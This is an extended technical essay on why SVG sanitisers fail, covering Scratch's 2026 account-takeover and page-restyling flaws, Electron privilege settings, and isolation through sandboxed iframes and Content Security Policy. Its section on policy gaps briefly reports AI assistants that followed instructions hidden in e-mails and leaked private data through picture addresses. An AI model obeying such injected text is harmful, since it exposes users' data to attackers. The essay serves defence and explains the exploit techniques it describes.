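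Victims gave similar accounts. In *Can anyone explain what the "canvas virus" is?*, DHUCDH asked about warnings that users were pasting under popular projects. One person answered that the attackers kept changing the person's profile text and using the account to post projects with pictures of dead deer. Another wrote that somebody had recovered an account after an attack.

Forum users argued over the word "virus". ScodexPerson rejected it because the cause was a flaw in Scratch, while another user defended it because, they said, the script copied itself into each victim's projects. Security researchers call a program that spreads like this a worm. The pasted warnings also described victims' projects turning into new copies of the trap, but many of the people who pasted them had not been victims, so the evidence that the script spread automatically is weaker than the evidence that it took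 over accounts.

The most informative report came from a user who signed out of Scratch before opening a project that promised a meme in the backdrop editor. The user described this in a reply to *Canvas virus explained*, Faucon16's repost of ScodexPerson's text from the day before. The screen went dark for about half a second and the browser returned to the home page, but the user lost nothing. Others who had commented on the project had stayed signed in, and they reported losing their projects. This difference is expected from cross-site scripting, because the script used the victim's logged-in session and a signed-out visitor had none. The same user also blamed the project for a crash and a drained battery, which nobody else confirmed.

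The warnings caused trouble too. One user admitted reporting a pasted warning to the moderators, thinking it was a hoax. Others advised everyone to download their projects as a backup and told victims to change their passwords.

GarboMuffin's disclosure was public before the attacks. In the thread about page decorations, a user linked to it and said that people could now hack accounts with it. Another user mentioned a site-wide hacking incident only later. This order does not prove that the attackers learned of the flaw from the disclosure. If the flaw was the one found in 2024, Scratch had left it open for more than a year by then, and others could have found it in the public code.

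### What the Scratch Team said and repaired

The Scratch Team, which runs the website, said little in these threads. Its clearest statement comes from a source code change its developers proposed, which a forum user copied into *Custom project page colors/styles in ordinary scratch (plus more things)* in May. The developers called their existing sanitising "piecemeal" and said a bigger problem was that Scratch loaded SVGs directly into the DOM, "an inherently unsafe operation". They proposed to measure drawings in a sandboxed iframe, a separate embedded page with restricted abilities, and to add a new cleaning function. Sending every SVG through that function was still on their to-do list, although a missed code path had exposed the costume editor.

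Between 15 and 22 May, users reported that the script flaw was fixed. One had e-mailed the Scratch Team and was told so. Another wrote that the security issue was gone but the styling was the same, and a third confirmed this for the custom styling on a test project. In August a user added that older versions of the offline editor were still vulnerable, as they had been after the 2020 repair.

### Restyling the whole page

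The decorations relied on another flaw. In *What?*, a thread from April 2026, a user was puzzled that the Scratch website changed its colours whenever they opened a certain project. Others explained that the project's author had put CSS into an SVG costume and that somebody had published a tutorial.

A style rule has a pattern that selects elements and a list of properties to give them. Once a drawing is in the page's DOM, its style rules match elements across the whole page, so a rule that turns circles gold also colours the circles in the website's own icons. Users moved the Scratch logo, changed the comment box and made the page flash red with such rules.

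None of the earlier repairs addressed this. Even a filter that removed every script and every reference to an outside file would have let through a style rule that changes colours, because the rule contains neither. Scratch's developers had to decide that a costume should not affect anything outside itself, then find a way to enforce that without breaking drawings that used styles normally.

In a reply that users quoted on 15 May, Paddle2See, a member of the Scratch Team, called the styling flaw a known issue that was probably harmless and gave no date for a repair. The flaw was minor compared with the script flaw, which had just caused children to lose their projects. Many users liked being able to restyle pages. One had a chat room with custom styling, and another had a game with its own logo and page style. But others pointed out that an author could replace the Scratch logo with something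 obscene or cover the page with explicit pictures. A sceptic answered that anyone could already draw such pictures in a costume. That is true, but an ordinary costume stays inside its project's stage and moderators can recognise what it shows, while restyling let an author alter the website around the project.

A few users feared that CSS could also install malware, and one cited CVE-2026-2441, a flaw in Chrome. Another user tried the public demonstration of that flaw and found that the crash required JavaScript as well as CSS.

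The restyling stopped working in early August. In *CSS Glitch Patch*, SmileHedgehog dated the repair to "around August 6th", and users added an entry about it to their changelog, *Scratch Changelog v3*, between 6 and 13 August. Projects that relied on the flaw lost their custom look. One user reported that they could no longer see costumes in the editor after visiting a formerly restyled project, though others doubted that the repair was the cause.

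The table sets out the flaws against the four conditions that a filter has to meet.

| Year | Class of flaw | Effect | Repair | Condition that had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Script elements in a costume | A stranger's script could run in the page | A regular expression that emptied script elements | Completeness |
| 2020 | Event handlers (CVE-2020-7750) | A stranger's script could run in the page | DOMPurify | Completeness |
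| 2022 | Links to outside files | HTTP leak | Removal of outside links | Completeness |
| 2023 | Outside references in style sheets | HTTP leak | A CSS parser | Completeness |
| 2024 | A path to Paper.js without the filter | A script could run when a user opened the costume editor | Users reported it fixed by 22 May 2026 | Coverage |
| 2025 | Further outside references in CSS | HTTP leak | Wider CSS checks | Completeness |
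| 2026 | Style rules that reached outside the drawing | A project could restyle the whole page | Users reported it fixed around 6 August 2026 | Completeness |

In most cases, Scratch's developers had either not listed something dangerous or not applied the filter everywhere. These problems are simpler than failures of agreement and stability, which account for most of the published bypasses of general-purpose sanitisers but do not appear in the table.

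### A language model searches for gaps

In 2026, GarboMuffin also tested how easily a language model could find such omissions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways past Scratch's filter and found one known gap and one new one.

Finding the known gap helps check the method, because it shows that the model could reach the same result as a specialist. The new gap is more worrying for Scratch, since the filter had already undergone seven years of repairs and GarboMuffin had studied it closely. One experiment on one filter cannot show how often such a search succeeds or how many false leads a person would have to discard.

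Developers can run the same search before they release a filter, and a model that finds omissions with little effort would especially help them make the filter complete. But attackers can run it too, and both sides can work from Scratch's public code.

### Is the approach doomed?

GarboMuffin's verdict is strongest for outside references and styles. CSS is already large and browser makers keep extending it, and any new feature that can refer to a file may require a new rule in every filter meant to prevent leaks. In a Hacker News comment on GarboMuffin's post, Simon Willison (simonw) called a Content Security Policy "the only credible fix for the HTTP leak problems". Such a policy is attached to a page and sets which scripts and resources the browser may load. The browser applies it to the request itself, so developers do not need to know every construct that could cause the request.

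Scratch's developers could have avoided most of the trouble with CSS by deleting every style sheet, but many harmless drawings need them. The logo that mnemonic used in its tests, for example, gets its colours from a short style sheet, and its shapes would turn black without it. A filter could copy each colour onto the shape it belongs to before deleting the sheet, but then the filter and the browser would again have to interpret CSS the same way.

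Scratch's repairs protected users for years, even though none of them fixed the filter completely. In this history, no script got through DOMPurify after Scratch adopted it in 2020. The most damaging flaw, in the costume editor, arose where Scratch had not used DOMPurify. The flaws in the filter itself also became less serious. In 2020 a gap could give an attacker control of a child's account, whereas later ones revealed a network address or changed the look of a page.

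Other developers still clean drawings and insert them. tldraw's team based the lists in its sanitiser on DOMPurify's. Grida describes DOMPurify's guarantee as "operational, not structural", meaning it holds only while developers keep installing new releases. A company with a small, well-maintained program may accept that condition. It suits Scratch less well, because schools and families run old copies of the desktop editor, other people maintain modified versions, and anyone can publish a costume for millions of children to open.

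The verdict therefore applies most strongly to Scratch's design, in which a filter was the only barrier between a stranger's drawing and the page that held the user's account. Scratch's developers came close to this view when they identified insertion into the DOM as the larger problem. They proposed to keep cleaning drawings but measure them outside the page, so that a drawing that got past the filter would no longer have the website's rights.

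## How a script in an image gains control of a computer

A script that gets into a page can do whatever the program running the page allows. In a browser tab, it can take over the visitor's account on one website, but it cannot read the visitor's documents or start programs. In some desktop programs, it can do both. mnemonic showed the difference with the event-handler flaw that Scratch's developers fixed in 2020. In the web version, a drawing could replace the whole editor with a photograph of one of the company's managers. In Scratch Desktop, a drawing opened a Windows command window, and an attacker could then have taken control of the computer.

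### Ambient authority, least privilege and the confused deputy

In computer security, authority means a program's ability to use a resource, such as a file or an account. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone entitled to pass. File permissions in Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux and macOS, work like this. When a program names a file, the system opens it if the account running the program has permission to use it, without checking whether anyone gave the program that file for the task at hand.

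Scripts in a web page have ambient authority over the visitor's account on that site. When a script sends the site a request, the browser normally attaches the cookie that proves the visitor has logged in, no matter who wrote the script.

Least privilege is the rule that every program should have only the privileges it needs for its task. Miller and colleagues credit it to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial paper from 1975. The rule limits how much authority a program has but not how the program uses it, which is what ambient authority concerns. A program that can write to only one file satisfies the rule if its task requires writing to that file, even if its authority over the file is ambient.

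A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from more than one source and is tricked into using it for the wrong purpose. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article about an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could use a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about the features people used and wrote them to a file in its own directory. To allow this, Tymshare's staff let the compiler write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

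One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler should have used its own permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which permission the operating system should apply.

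Stricter use of least privilege would have reduced the damage without removing the flaw. If the compiler could have written only to the statistics file, the billing records would have been safe. But the compiler needed access to the statistics file to do its job, so a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming that file.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing records could not supply a capability for them. Miller and colleagues add that removing ambient authority helps programmers avoid confused deputies but does not guarantee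 it. A program that tries every capability it holds until one works can still use the wrong one.

### How Electron turns a web page into a desktop program

Electron is a framework for building desktop programs out of web pages. Slack, Discord, Scratch Desktop and Microsoft's programming editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) use it. It combines Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, with Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser and lets it read files and start other programs. Developers can reuse a website's code in a desktop program, where that code may have far more power. Electron's developer guide *Security* warns that showing strangers' content is very risky and that Electron was not built to do it safely.

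An Electron program runs as several processes, which the operating system keeps separate. Electron's *Process Model* describes two main types. The main process starts the program, opens its windows and can use everything in Node.js. Each window has a renderer process, which draws a web page and runs the page's scripts. Electron took this design from Chrome, whose developers gave each tab its own process to limit the harm a faulty or malicious page could do to the rest of the browser.

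A page often needs something that only the main process can do, such as saving a file. The developer can provide access to it through a preload script, which runs in the renderer before the page loads and has more power than the page. The preload script gives the page a set of functions called the bridge. When the page calls one of them, the preload script sends a message to the main process, which does the work. These functions are called privileged APIs because they let the page's code affect things outside the page.

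Three settings determine what the page's scripts can reach besides the bridge.

| Setting | What it withholds from scripts in the page | Default since |
|---|---|---|
| Node.js integration off | Direct use of Node.js, including its functions for reading files and starting programs | Electron 5 (2019) |
| Context isolation on | The preload script's own objects and Electron's internal code | Electron 12 (2021) |
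| Renderer sandbox on | Most of the operating system's resources, even if an attacker takes over the whole renderer process | Electron 20 (2022) |

Early versions of Electron gave every page full access to Node.js because this made development easier. An attacker who got a script into a page could run any code on the victim's computer, which security researchers call remote code execution. Electron changed the default in version 5, citing security.

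Turning off Node.js integration isn't enough if the page shares its JavaScript environment with the preload script. A script in the page could then alter built-in functions that the preload script relies on, and so gain powers the developer never meant to offer. According to Electron's *Context Isolation*, the setting of that name gives the preload script a separate environment, so the page receives only what the developer puts on the bridge.

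The sandbox protects against a different kind of attack, in which an injected script can use a flaw in the browser engine to escape the limits of JavaScript and take over the renderer process. Electron's *Process Sandboxing* explains that a sandboxed process can freely use only processor time and memory, and has to send a request to a more privileged process for anything else. Turning on Node.js integration also turns off the sandbox for that renderer, so this one setting removes two protections.

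### The same script in three settings

Suppose a drawing program exists both as a website and as an Electron program, and its filter misses a script in a stranger's SVG. In one version of the desktop program, Node.js integration is on. In another, all three protections are in place and the bridge has only two functions, one that loads the program's preferences and one that saves the current drawing after the user picks a location in a dialog box. The table lists what the script can reach in each case.

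| Resource | Browser tab | Desktop program with Node.js integration | Desktop program with a narrow bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page and the open drawing | Can read and change both | Can read and change both | Can read and change both |
| The user's account with the drawing service | Can act as the user while logged in | Can act as the user while logged in | Can act as the user while logged in |
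| Files on the computer | Only files that the user selects | Every file that the user's account can open | The preferences, and a drawing saved where the user chooses |
| Other programs | Cannot run them freely | Can start any program that the user can start | Cannot run them freely |
| Outside servers | Can send them what the page contains, unless a Content Security Policy prevents it | Can send them any file it can read | Can send them what the page contains, unless a Content Security Policy prevents it |

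Even with a narrow bridge, the script can still damage the user's work or post in the user's name, as it could in a browser. A Content Security Policy is much less useful once Node.js integration is on, because the policy covers the page's own requests and a script can make others through Node.js.

With Node.js integration, the script can do everything it could do in a browser tab and everything the user's account can do on the computer. With a bridge, it can do everything it could do in a browser tab, plus whatever the bridge's functions do for any input that the main process accepts. The developer may have intended each function for one harmless purpose, but the script can call it with any input.

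The save function in the example takes the drawing from the page and the location from the user. If a developer changed it to take the location from the page as well, the script could overwrite any file that the user is allowed to change. The main process would be a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler, because it would use the user's authority on a file that a stranger had named. The dialog box prevents this by having the user choose the file and authorise the program to write to it in one step. A function that ran any command it received would be worse, because it would give the script everything in U.

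The narrow bridge also follows the principle of least privilege, because a page that shows drawings does not need to start other programs. Node.js integration violates that principle. The authority it gives is ambient, meaning that every script in the page has it as soon as the page loads.

### Scratch Desktop and TurboWarp Desktop

Scratch Desktop gave scripts in the page access to Node.js and to Electron's functions, so a script from a costume could start programs without exploiting a second flaw. mnemonic also found that an attacker could put the malicious drawing inside an ordinary project file, so the victim did not have to open or import an image.

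Hardy wrote that the code of Tymshare's compiler was correct at first and became wrong when the staff gave the program a new permission. Scratch's measuring code was unsafe even on the website, but packaging it with Node.js made the flaw much more dangerous. Scratch's developers repaired it in October 2020 by cleaning the drawings, more than a year after Electron had turned Node.js integration off by default. More than five years later, the costume-editor flaw that users discussed in *Custom project page colors/styles in ordinary scratch (plus more things)* again let a stranger's project run code on the computer.

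TurboWarp's developers dropped Node.js integration from their desktop program in 2021. They have to protect users from extensions as well as drawings, because TurboWarp lets people add blocks written by others. In the notes with the source code, they say this makes their desktop program significantly more complicated than Scratch's.

Removing Node.js integration did not fully protect the user's files from malicious projects. releasealert.dev's *TurboWarp/desktop* reproduces the entry for CVE-2023-40168, a flaw that let a project or extension read any file on the computer and upload it to a server. The user only had to open the project or load the extension. The web version was unaffected, which suggests that the flaw came from the desktop program's extra access. The developers withdrew their first fix and replaced it, and version 1.8.0 was safe. TurboWarp's changelog records that they later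 rewrote the whole desktop program for better security.

The flaw in TurboWarp was serious, rated 7.4 out of 10 for severity, but the entry describes stealing files, not running programs. The flaw in Scratch Desktop allowed both and was rated 9.6. TurboWarp's change made a successful attack less harmful but did not prevent one.

### A colour theme in an AI programming tool

Programs built around AI agents can have the same weakness. Kiro is a code editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS) with AI agents that help developers write software. The panel that displays the agent is a web page. AWS's *CVE-2026-5429* (2026) reports that Kiro inserted the name of a colour theme into a web page without cleaning the name first. An attacker could put a malicious theme name in a workspace (a project folder) and run arbitrary code if a developer opened the workspace and agreed to trust it. AWS fixed the flaw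 in version 0.8.140 and told people who maintain modified copies of Kiro to add the fix.

The attack exploited an ordinary cross-site scripting flaw in a page from which a script could reach the rest of the computer, and it didn't require deceiving the language model. The flaw was easier to avoid than those in Scratch, because a theme's name is plain text that Kiro's developers could have escaped.

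The trust prompt gave users some protection, but it asked them to judge a whole folder. A developer who wants to work on a stranger's code has a good reason to agree, and may not expect the name of a colour theme to run code. VS Code also asks whether the user trusts a folder. *ElectroVolt*, presented by Krishna, Garrett and colleagues at the Black Hat security conference in 2022, described a flaw that let code run even when the user had not trusted the folder. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

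One flaw in Kiro can't show how common the problem is among AI tools. But these tools often need access to files and commands, so a script that gets into one may gain a great deal of authority.

### Have safe defaults solved the problem?

Current versions of Electron enable all three protections by default. Copes points out in *Preload and IPC* that a compromised page can then do only what the bridge allows. If Scratch Desktop had used these settings and a narrow bridge, the drawing that opened a command window could have done little more than it could on the website.

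New defaults do not protect a program whose developers have overridden them. Trilium Notes, a note-taking program, let its users' scripts call Node.js directly, which made them more powerful. According to Trilium Notes' *v0.104.0*, any script injected into a note could therefore run code on the computer. The developers replaced this access with a separate set of functions in version 0.104.0.

Large programs may need years to adopt a protection because much of their code assumes the protection is absent. Pasero (2022), in *Migrating VS Code to Process Sandboxing*, reports that VS Code's developers began moving the editor to the sandbox in early 2020 and expected to finish in early 2023. VS Code is one of the best-known Electron programs, and Microsoft, which develops it, had the staff for the work.

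The protections can also have flaws. Doyensec's *Modern Alchemy* (2017) describes how a page could bypass the setting that turned off Node.js integration, and reports six earlier bypasses. Electron's maintainers had already found the flaw when Doyensec reported it, and they fixed it within days in version 1.6.8. But every Electron program contains its own copy of the framework, so users remained exposed until each program's developers released an update.

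Krishna and colleagues found that this delay still mattered in 2022. They achieved remote code execution in 20 Electron programs, including Notion, Mattermost and JupyterLab. Several of their attacks combined an injected script with a flaw in an outdated browser engine. Electron's maintainers acknowledge that the framework will always be behind Chrome in security. They have fewer resources than Chromium's developers, must support thousands of programs that behave differently, and cannot send updates directly to users.

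Some of Electron's other defaults remain permissive. According to its security guide, Electron automatically approves every request a page makes for permissions such as notifications, unless the developer adds code to handle these requests. In a browser, the user would usually see a prompt.

Even a fully updated program with safe settings can have a bridge that is too broad. Electron's documentation gives the example of a preload script that offers the page a general function for sending messages. The page, and any script injected into it, can then send the main process any message, including messages that the developer intended for other parts of the program. Copes reports seeing this kind of bridge in many tutorials, so developers may copy it without realising what they have exposed.

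Developers can fix this by offering one function for each permitted message and setting the message's name in the preload script. Electron's maintainers have also made the mistake harder to make. Electron's *contextBridge* states that developers can no longer pass the entire messaging object to the page, and Electron's *docs* now warn against exposing the framework's functions to untrusted content. These measures cover the most obvious cases, but Electron cannot detect whether a developer's own function is broader than the program needs.

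In one of Krishna's cases, such a function let a script obtain files that the sandbox kept it from reading directly. The program's renderer was sandboxed, but context isolation was off in some windows, so a script could reach the messaging functions. The sandbox worked as designed, but the main process acted as a confused deputy because it would read any file whose path it received.

Electron advises developers to check which page sent each message. This blocks requests from a foreign page embedded in the program, but an injected script runs inside the program's own page and passes the check. The main process therefore has to assume that a stranger may have sent any message, and limit what each one can do. Copes recommends treating every function on the bridge as a permanent public interface, because one is easy to add but hard to remove once other code depends on it. A program that only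 needs to show or measure strangers' drawings can do so in a separate page with no bridge.

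## Isolating untrusted content instead of cleaning it

A sanitiser tries to make hostile content harmless. Isolation leaves the content unchanged and relies on the browser, or another program, to restrict what it can do.

A sanitiser has to produce safe output for every possible file. Isolation limits what a file can do, whatever it contains, as long as the browser enforces the limits. The developer chooses a short list of permissions for the place where the program puts the file, such as whether it can run scripts or contact a server, and does not have to predict every file that a stranger might write.

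Isolation removes the need for three of the four conditions for a safe filter: completeness, agreement and stability. An unlisted element or a second parse does no harm where nothing can run or load. Coverage still matters, because an SVG that reaches the page by a route that isn't isolated has the page's permissions.

### Four tools

The image tag is the simplest tool. It blocks scripts, outside resources and interaction. An attacker cannot get round these limits by wrapping HTML inside the drawing, because W3C applies the same processing mode to the contents of a foreignObject element. The ban on outside resources hides the viewer's address, and Pieters (2024) points out that without it an SVG could also "phone home" when the reader scrolls to it. According to MDN's *SVG as an Image*, Firefox does not mark visited links in such images. If it did, a page could copy the image onto a canvas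 and read the colour of a link from the pixels to learn which sites the viewer had visited.

Converting the SVG to a PNG and passing on only the PNG goes further, because a PNG has no place for a script or a link. The converter is still at risk, since it has to read the untrusted file. The design document for Donner, an SVG library with its own editor, describes a plan for a separate process that receives an SVG, returns a PNG and exits. If a malformed drawing crashed that process, the editor would receive an error code and keep running. The planned test feeds the process a collection of difficult files and checks that the editor never crashes. A converter also needs to block external references, or it will contact a server chosen by the file's author.

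A site can also serve uploads from a separate origin. A script in an SVG on a separate domain can run when someone opens the file, but it cannot act in the visitor's account on the main site. It may still be able to interfere with other users' files on the same domain. Observable, a service for interactive notebooks, keeps all its users' notebooks on one such domain. A reply in the Observable forum thread *Iframe sandbox attribute* explains that giving notebooks their real origin would let one notebook read the cookies that another had set.

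A sandboxed iframe solves that problem by giving each embedded page its own origin. WHATWG's *The iframe element* specifies that a sandbox attribute with no keywords turns off scripts and forms, stops links from opening in other frames, and treats the content as coming from an origin that matches no other. Developers can add keywords to restore individual abilities. Nested frames inherit the outer frame's restrictions, so a hostile page cannot escape them by embedding its content again.

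The sandbox does not stop the page from loading external images, so developers combine it with a Content Security Policy. Each directive in the policy lists the permitted sources for one kind of resource. Ahmed Fasih's bookmarking server, which Willison describes in *12 posts tagged “content-security-policy”*, uses a one-line policy to stop saved copies of web pages from fetching anything from other sites.

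Servers usually send the policy in a header, but a developer can also write it in a tag at the top of the embedded page. Willison (2026), in *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe?*, tested whether a hostile script could disable the policy by removing the tag, changing it or replacing the whole document. The policy held each time in both Chromium and Firefox, because the browser applies it as soon as it parses the tag.

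An iframe protects a site only while the file stays inside the iframe. WHATWG warns that sandboxing helps little if an attacker can persuade the user to open the hostile file directly, and recommends serving such files from a dedicated domain. A server can also send the sandbox restrictions in a policy header with the file, so they apply wherever the file opens.

### How TurboWarp measures a drawing

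Like Scratch, TurboWarp needs the bounding box of each costume, which the image tag cannot provide. In the post that called Scratch's filter doomed, GarboMuffin also explained TurboWarp's alternative, which uses a sandboxed iframe. These lines show a simplified frame of the same design:

```
<iframe sandbox="allow-same-origin"></iframe>

<!-- At the top of the page inside the frame: -->
<meta http-equiv="Content-Security-Policy" content="
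  default-src 'none';
  style-src 'unsafe-inline';
  img-src data:;
  font-src data:">
```

The sandbox attribute turns off scripts in the frame, so event handlers and `javascript:` links in the drawing do nothing, even if no filter has recognised them.

The keyword allow-same-origin gives the frame the same origin as TurboWarp's own page. This lets TurboWarp's scripts, which run in the surrounding page, access the drawing inside the frame and get its bounding box from the browser. An attacker could exploit the shared origin only by running code in it, and nothing in the drawing can run.

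Many developers do not expect this. In the MDN request *Clarify parent-side DOM access with allow-same-origin in &lt;iframe&gt; sandbox*, omidfarhangnia describes having assumed that a page could measure a frame's content only if the frame allowed scripts. Developers who assume this may turn on scripts just to read a height. The request includes an example of a page reading the height of a frame with only same-origin access.

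The policy inside the frame begins with default-src 'none', which forbids every kind of loading that the later lines do not permit. The style-src line lets the drawing use its own style rules. Its keyword contains "unsafe" because stray styles can do harm in an ordinary page, but here they can affect only the frame. The last two lines permit pictures and fonts contained in the SVG file. The browser refuses any request from a style sheet for an outside picture, whichever CSS feature is used.

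TurboWarp still runs DOMPurify as a second layer. To run a script during measurement, an attacker would have to get past both DOMPurify and the browser's sandbox. Cleaning the drawing also protects users if it later leaves the frame, for example when another part of the program opens it.

With the policy in place, TurboWarp's developers deleted their CSS filter. GarboMuffin reports that neither the outside-reference leaks of 2026 nor the page restyling affected TurboWarp. GarboMuffin develops the program and is not neutral, but the result follows from the design. Style rules match elements only in their own document, and the frame's document contains only the drawing.

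### Scripts or a shared origin, but not both

TurboWarp's frame would offer almost no protection if it also allowed scripts. A script in the frame that shares the surrounding page's origin can use that page's DOM to remove the iframe's sandbox attribute. The browser applies sandbox restrictions when it loads a document into the frame, so the script must then reload its own page to escape them.

Firefox prints a warning for developers who combine the two permissions, according to a comment on a Mozilla bug report. Biome's *noUnsafeIframeSandbox (HTML)*, a rule in a program that checks source code, treats the combination as an error. The combination is acceptable in one common case, when a site embeds content such as a map from another company's domain. There, allow-same-origin gives the map the map company's origin, so its scripts still cannot reach the embedding page. WHATWG gives this example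 and notes that the sandbox still helps by blocking pop-ups and plugins. Biome's rule looks for the two keywords together, so it would flag the map too.

| Permissions in the sandbox | Can the content run scripts? | Can the surrounding page measure it directly? | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | Showing a document with links and animations |
| Same origin only | No | Yes, if the content comes from the page's own origin | Measuring a drawing |
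| Scripts only | Yes | No | Running a stranger's program |
| Both | Yes | Yes, if the content comes from the page's own origin | Trusted services on another domain |

Content that has to run code needs the opposite of TurboWarp's choice, a sandbox that allows scripts but not a shared origin. Rogers describes a case where untrusted HTML may need its JavaScript to work. A sanitiser that removes all scripts would break this HTML, and so would the default sandbox, which would also keep the surrounding page from interacting with it.

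The surrounding page cannot look inside a frame of another origin, so the frame has to report its own measurements. Willison's prototype in *Seamless Sandboxed Iframe* adds a small script to the untrusted content, which sends the page a message whenever the content's height changes. The page then resizes the frame so that the reader sees no inner scroll bar. But the untrusted code runs in the same frame as the reporting script and can send false messages. If the page accepted any height, the frame could become so tall that it pushed everything below it out of sight, so the page should set a maximum. TurboWarp doesn't have this problem because its own code takes the measurements.

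### Scratch changes its approach

In the code change where Scratch's developers called their existing sanitising "piecemeal", they proposed a design much like TurboWarp's, with both a cleaning function and a sandboxed iframe for measuring drawings. According to the description that a user copied into *Custom project page colors/styles in ordinary scratch (plus more things)*, the developers wrote tests for the sandbox, the cleaning, and measuring drawings inside the frame.

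One user expected the sandbox to end most SVG attacks once Scratch had released it "in full". On 22 May 2026, after the script flaw was gone, users could still restyle project pages. A costume confined to the sandbox could not have done that, so at least one drawing was still reaching the page directly. Scratch may not yet have released the sandbox, or another part of the program may have bypassed it. Restyling stopped working in August, which fits a completed move to isolation, but SmileHedgehog and the others who noticed the repair did not report how the developers made it.

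### Browser flaws and shared processes

Isolation makes the browser responsible for security. If the browser fails to enforce a restriction, every site that relies on that restriction is exposed. Before version 50.1, for example, Firefox let SVG images send outside requests. Isolation is usually still worthwhile for a website, because browsers update automatically. The benefit is smaller for Electron programs, which can lag behind on updates.

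TurboWarp's type of frame also runs in the same process as the surrounding page, because the page can read the frame's DOM at any moment. A drawing with an enormous number of shapes can therefore slow down or freeze the whole editor without running a script. A separate process like the one in Donner's design can contain a crash, and the main program can stop that process if it takes too long.

### Gaps in a Content Security Policy

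A policy is only as strict as the addresses on it. Willison collected several cases in which AI assistants followed instructions hidden in e-mails or other documents and put private data into the address of a picture. The policies should have stopped the browser from sending the data to an attacker, but each list of trusted addresses had a gap:

- Superhuman, an e-mail program, allowed pictures from Google's document domain. Google Forms uses the same domain and stores data that arrives in a request, so an attacker could collect the data in a form.
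- Salesforce's policy still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received the data on their own server.
- Microsoft 365 Copilot's list covered a domain with an open redirector, which forwarded the request to any address.

All three companies have fixed these flaws. Even a correct list of trusted domains can later become unsafe, because a domain's owner may add a new service or let the registration lapse. TurboWarp's design avoids this problem by trusting no outside address.

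Programs that need outside data cannot be isolated so strictly. In one of Willison's experiments, the page asks the user whether to add each blocked address to the list of allowed ones. The user sees where the program tried to connect, but may have no way to tell whether the address is safe or what the program will send there.

A policy in the main page is also a weak substitute for a frame. Grida notes that such a policy can block inline scripts, event handlers and links to code, but not the animations that rewrite a link. A site that permits inline scripts for other reasons loses most of this protection. Library developers can't rely on a policy either, because each customer's website sets its own. tldraw's developers decided against using a policy alone for that reason.

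### What isolation makes harder

Isolation is most limiting in an editor, which needs direct access to the shapes. If the drawing is in a frame from another origin, the page can reach the shapes only by exchanging messages with code in the frame. According to Grida, editing a drawing in place does not work across that boundary.

Some editors therefore convert the drawing into their own shapes and discard the SVG. Figma, a design program, turns imported SVGs into its own vector objects and drops scripts, event handlers and embedded HTML because it has no equivalent objects for them. Penpot, an open-source alternative, does the same for most elements but has a special type for markup it cannot convert. Unlike a sanitiser, this kind of converter creates a new drawing from the shapes it supports, so a new browser feature cannot pass through unnoticed. The user may lose effects the editor does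 not support and cannot get the original file back unchanged.

Grida calls the protection structural and says it doesn't need a new fix for each new flaw. This is true only if the importer never puts the original markup into a live page while reading it. Paper.js, the library behind Scratch's costume editor, also has its own model of a drawing, but that did not stop scripts from running.

Developers who have to keep the original markup in the page still need a sanitiser, and the browser's built-in one offers limited help. It does not clean CSS and excludes style elements by default, as a commenter pointed out in the Hacker News discussion of *The woes of sanitizing SVGs*. Another commenter wished for a sandbox attribute on SVG elements inside a page, which browsers do not offer. It would isolate the SVG while keeping direct access to it.

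### Misleading pictures

None of these tools can stop a picture from deceiving the person who views it. A stranger can draw a fake login box, a false security warning or a phone number for fraudulent technical support, and it will look the same whether the browser displays it through an image tag or it is first converted to a PNG.

The risk grows with the permissions the content is given. Users cannot type into a picture of a password box, but they can type into a working one in a frame that allows forms, and the form may send the password to a stranger. Browsers limit some imitations. Under WHATWG's rules, for example, a sandboxed page without same-origin access cannot open the browser's simple dialog boxes. A site can add a visible border and a label saying who supplied the content, and moderators can remove deceptive pictures, but users have to notice the border and label, and someone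 has to notice the deception.

### Message channels

A program in a frame often needs something from outside it, and Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing databases, shows how developers can provide it. *Datasette Apps* (Willison, 2026) introduced small programs that users can write, or have an AI tool write, and run inside Datasette. According to the announcement, each app runs in a frame that allows scripts and forms but no shared origin, so that a mistake in AI-written code can't leak or damage the data.

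An app needs data to be useful, so Datasette lets it send database queries as messages to the surrounding page. The page checks that the database is on an allowlist before running a query, and these queries can only read data. To change data, an app must use a stored query that was written in advance and that Datasette has been configured to permit for that app.

The bridge gives the frame back some of the authority that the sandbox took away. A malicious app cannot delete a table with a read-only query, but it can read every private record in the databases on its list. The policy then has to stop the app from sending those records elsewhere, and one careless entry in the policy could allow it. The developer has to limit the bridge's functions as strictly as those in an Electron program. The small web apps that Anthropic's Claude builds for users need the same limits, since they gained a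 function for sending prompts to the model.

The channel also has to reach the right recipient. Willison first used the browser's general messaging function, but one of the language models helping with the code warned that an attacker might exploit it if the frame loaded code from an untrusted domain. *Datasette Apps* explains that Willison doubted this applied to Datasette but switched to a dedicated channel as an extra defence. Such a channel belongs to the document that received it, so a new page loaded in the frame does not inherit the connection.

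### Matching the tool to the need

The table gives the least permissive tool for each task. "Strict policy" means a Content Security Policy that blocks outside loading.

| What the program needs to do | Least permissive tool | What a hostile file can still do | What the program gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a drawing | An image tag, or conversion to pixels if the picture will also go to programs that may not restrict SVGs | Mislead the viewer | Access to the shapes, and any outside fonts or pictures |
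| Measure a drawing | A sandboxed iframe with same-origin access, no scripts and a strict policy | Slow down the program | Outside fonts, so some text may have a different width |
| Edit a drawing | Conversion into the editor's own shapes, or a sanitiser with a strict policy if the original markup has to survive | Exploit flaws in the importer or sanitiser | With conversion, unsupported effects and the original markup |
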